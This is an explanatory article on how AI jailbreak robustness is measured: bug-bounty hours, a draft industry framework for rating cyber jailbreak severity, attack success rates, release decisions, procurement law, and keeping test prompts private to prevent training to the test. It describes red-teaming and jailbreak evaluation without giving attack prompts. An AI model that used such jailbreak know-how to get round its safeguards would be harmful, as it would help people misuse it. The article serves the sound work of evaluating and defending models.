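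The next generation, Constitutional Classifiers++, appeared in January 2026. Red-teamers made 198,000 attempts in 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. The number of hours is more informative than a rate of one in 198,000 because red-teamers' attempts aren't a random sample.

The time needed to find a jailbreak varies a lot by chance. Suppose bounty hunters find a universal jailbreak once every 3,700 hours on average, the rate in the public contest. They would then find none in 1,000 hours about 76% of the time. Bounty hunters found none in just over 1,000 hours of Anthropic's bounty for Fable 5, so that result is weak evidence that Fable 5 is harder to break than the version in the public contest.

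Since July 2026, Anthropic has also accepted reports of possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. An open programme can catch flaws that appear after launch, but its results are hard to turn into a statistic because nobody knows how long people searched without finding anything.

Someone also has to decide whether a reported jailbreak is real. After Fable 5 launched, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken it. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic may well be right, but it was judging a claim against its own product. An agreed scale for jailbreak severity would give outsiders a way to check such judgements.

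### A severity rating for a single jailbreak

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework for cyber jailbreaks. The framework scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four scales, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the draft before then.

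| Scale | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Gives the attacker nothing beyond existing tools and models | Lets the model attack about as well as it could without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs a skilled person to steer it | Lets a novice run an automated attack with little effort |
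| Ease of discovery | Takes great expense, privileged access or special equipment to find | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope describe how serious the jailbreak is, while the other two scales describe how likely people are to find and use it. The scores add up to a final rating from low to critical, but capability gain limits how low or high that rating can go. A score of zero means that the company can handle the jailbreak through its ordinary policies and security procedures, though the jailbreak may still be harmful.

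This rating measures how much capability a jailbreak adds, while an ASR measures how often it works. Suppose, as an invented example, that one jailbreak works on 90% of tries but only helps with flooding a website with traffic, a service that criminals already sell. A second works on 2% of tries but makes the model write attacks that no other tool can produce. The first looks 45 times worse by success rate, but it scores zero for capability gain, and the second could score three. An attacker who can try the second one 35 times has about an even chance of success, so its low rate offers little protection.

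A jailbreak's severity rating can also change while its ASR stays the same. In July, Anthropic published its own draft scale, with similar criteria and levels from 0 to 4. One example is a hypothetical jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. At that time, no other tool could find the flaw, so the jailbreak would have been rated severe. Today every scanner detects it, so the rating would be 0. The model does the same thing in both cases, so its ASR would not change.

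Rating jailbreaks by how much they give attackers beyond existing tools helps a company decide what to fix first. But those tools include other companies' AI models, so if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, jailbreaks of the company's own model are rated less severe even though the total danger has risen.

Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that the results on FAR.AI's leaderboard weren't a comprehensive assessment of Gemini because jailbreaks differ in severity. His objection is fair, since FAR.AI didn't check whether the answers were correct. But it doesn't explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro did so much worse than two of its rivals against the same attacks.

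A severity rating can't replace the ASR because it applies only to jailbreaks that somebody has found. The Fable 5.1 card reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak, but that result depends on how hard people looked and doesn't by itself rule out jailbreaks one severity level down. To rate capability gain, a reviewer must also know what the model can do without safeguards, so the framework depends on the kind of capability testing that Bowen and colleagues want companies to publish.

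### Deciding whether to release a model

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies. The policies it studied set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help develop biological weapons, and commit the company to testing whether a model is close to reaching them. Companies then use jailbreak results as evidence that their safeguards are strong enough for a model with those capabilities.

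For example, Anthropic judged that Fable 5.1 could help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, so it kept the biology safeguards from Fable 5. The model's cyber skills had improved, so Anthropic set its cyber classifiers to also block some harmless and borderline requests while it worked on making the classifiers more robust. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin". When a company can't yet show that a more precise filter would withstand jailbreaks, it blocks some users' harmless requests too.

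The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers and researchers are trying to turn safeguard tests into estimates of the risk that remains. Besides the attack success rate (ASR), such an estimate requires the developer to judge how many people will try to misuse the model, how long they will persist, and how much harm a success would cause. Two companies that agree on the ASR could therefore reach opposite decisions because they judge these other factors differently.

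Governments can also act on a single jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. Fable 5 withstood FAR.AI's test, so a ranking by ASR wouldn't have predicted the government's decision. A narrow jailbreak may still matter a great deal if it unlocks a dangerous enough capability.

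### Procurement and the law

AI buyers have few agreed standards. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, notes that a new weapon must meet procurement standards and pass independent tests before the military uses it, but that AI has no equivalent rules. Yet the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 to bring commercial AI into military and intelligence work. Under the proposal, government agencies would define hazard levels for AI, require safeguards for each level, and send independent examiners into the companies.

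For private buyers, MLCommons designed its jailbreak benchmark to provide evidence for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The evidence includes datasets, settings and logs that an auditor can inspect. It shows that a company tested its system in a documented way, but it doesn't mean the system scored well. If a contract only required "an ASR below 5%", a developer could easily satisfy it by testing with a weak attack. The contract would also need to name the test version, the number of tries and the product's settings, and require a new test whenever the developer updates the model.

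The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Its Safety and Security chapter calls for safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure, including jailbreaks, but doesn't set a maximum attack success rate. Developers have to decide what is robust enough and justify the decision to the EU's AI Office.

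METR (2025) wrote an example of a safety framework that a company might adopt under the Code. In it, the company identifies a risk, analyses it and then decides whether to accept it. A jailbreak test mainly informs the analysis. To decide whether to accept the risk, the company also needs a standard, which an ASR can't provide.

Anthropic uses one compliance framework for both the EU Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Under this framework, outside evaluators test versions of a model with and without its harmlessness training, and Anthropic considers their findings when deciding whether to launch. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) observes that new laws increasingly use such frameworks to hold companies accountable. It assesses twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria to determine what each company had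 committed to. A vague promise of "robust safeguards" is hard to enforce because almost any attack success rate could satisfy it.

### Training to the test

Once a score affects sales or a regulator's opinion, a developer has a reason to improve the score directly, most simply by training the model to refuse the prompts in the test. A developer may also train on test prompts unintentionally, because public prompts spread across the internet and can end up in training data.

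Hiding the prompts makes it harder to train on the test. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard, built on 1,000 human-written prompts, has been retired since January 2025. Scale AI has published 500 of the 1,010 attack prompts in its newer test, FORTRESS, and kept the rest private. This split can also help detect training on the test. Suppose attacks succeed on 5% of the public prompts and 15% of the private ones. With about 500 prompts in each set, chance would almost never produce so large a gap if the two sets were equally hard. However, Scale AI's leaderboard combines both sets into one score, so readers can't use it to make this check.

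To test a hosted model with hidden prompts, the tester has to send them to the company that runs it, and they may remain in the company's logs. A promise not to keep or train on the prompts helps, but outsiders can't easily verify it. Secrecy also stops other researchers from repeating the test or noticing that some of its requests are harmless.

Changing the attacks regularly makes memorising old ones less useful, but a model's score may then change because the test did. MLCommons plans to review its list of attack types periodically while keeping results comparable over time. One way to keep them comparable is to run both the old and new attacks on the same unchanged models for one round. If those models' average ASR is 10% on the old attacks and 16% on the new ones, the new attacks are stronger, and a newly tested model that scores 16% may be no weaker than one that scored 10% the year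 before. This comparison is approximate because the new attacks may raise ASR more for some models than for others.

Another approach would combine the auditable code that MLCommons wants with random sampling like FAR.AI's. A tester could publish the code, draw a new random sample of attacks for each round, and release that sample when the round ends. Other researchers could then check past results, while developers wouldn't know the next attacks. Developers could still train against the published building blocks, which would make their models more resistant to those techniques but possibly not to new ones.

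None of this helps if the tester has a reason to favour a company. Gray Swan (2026) funds its own public evaluations and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy, but it also does private evaluations for AI labs, so it may still want to keep the companies it ranks as customers. Public funding or a pool that many companies pay into could weaken that incentive. Even with an independent tester, readers have to trust results they can't reproduce if the prompts are private, so an outside auditor should be able to inspect the prompts, the judge and the full record of responses.
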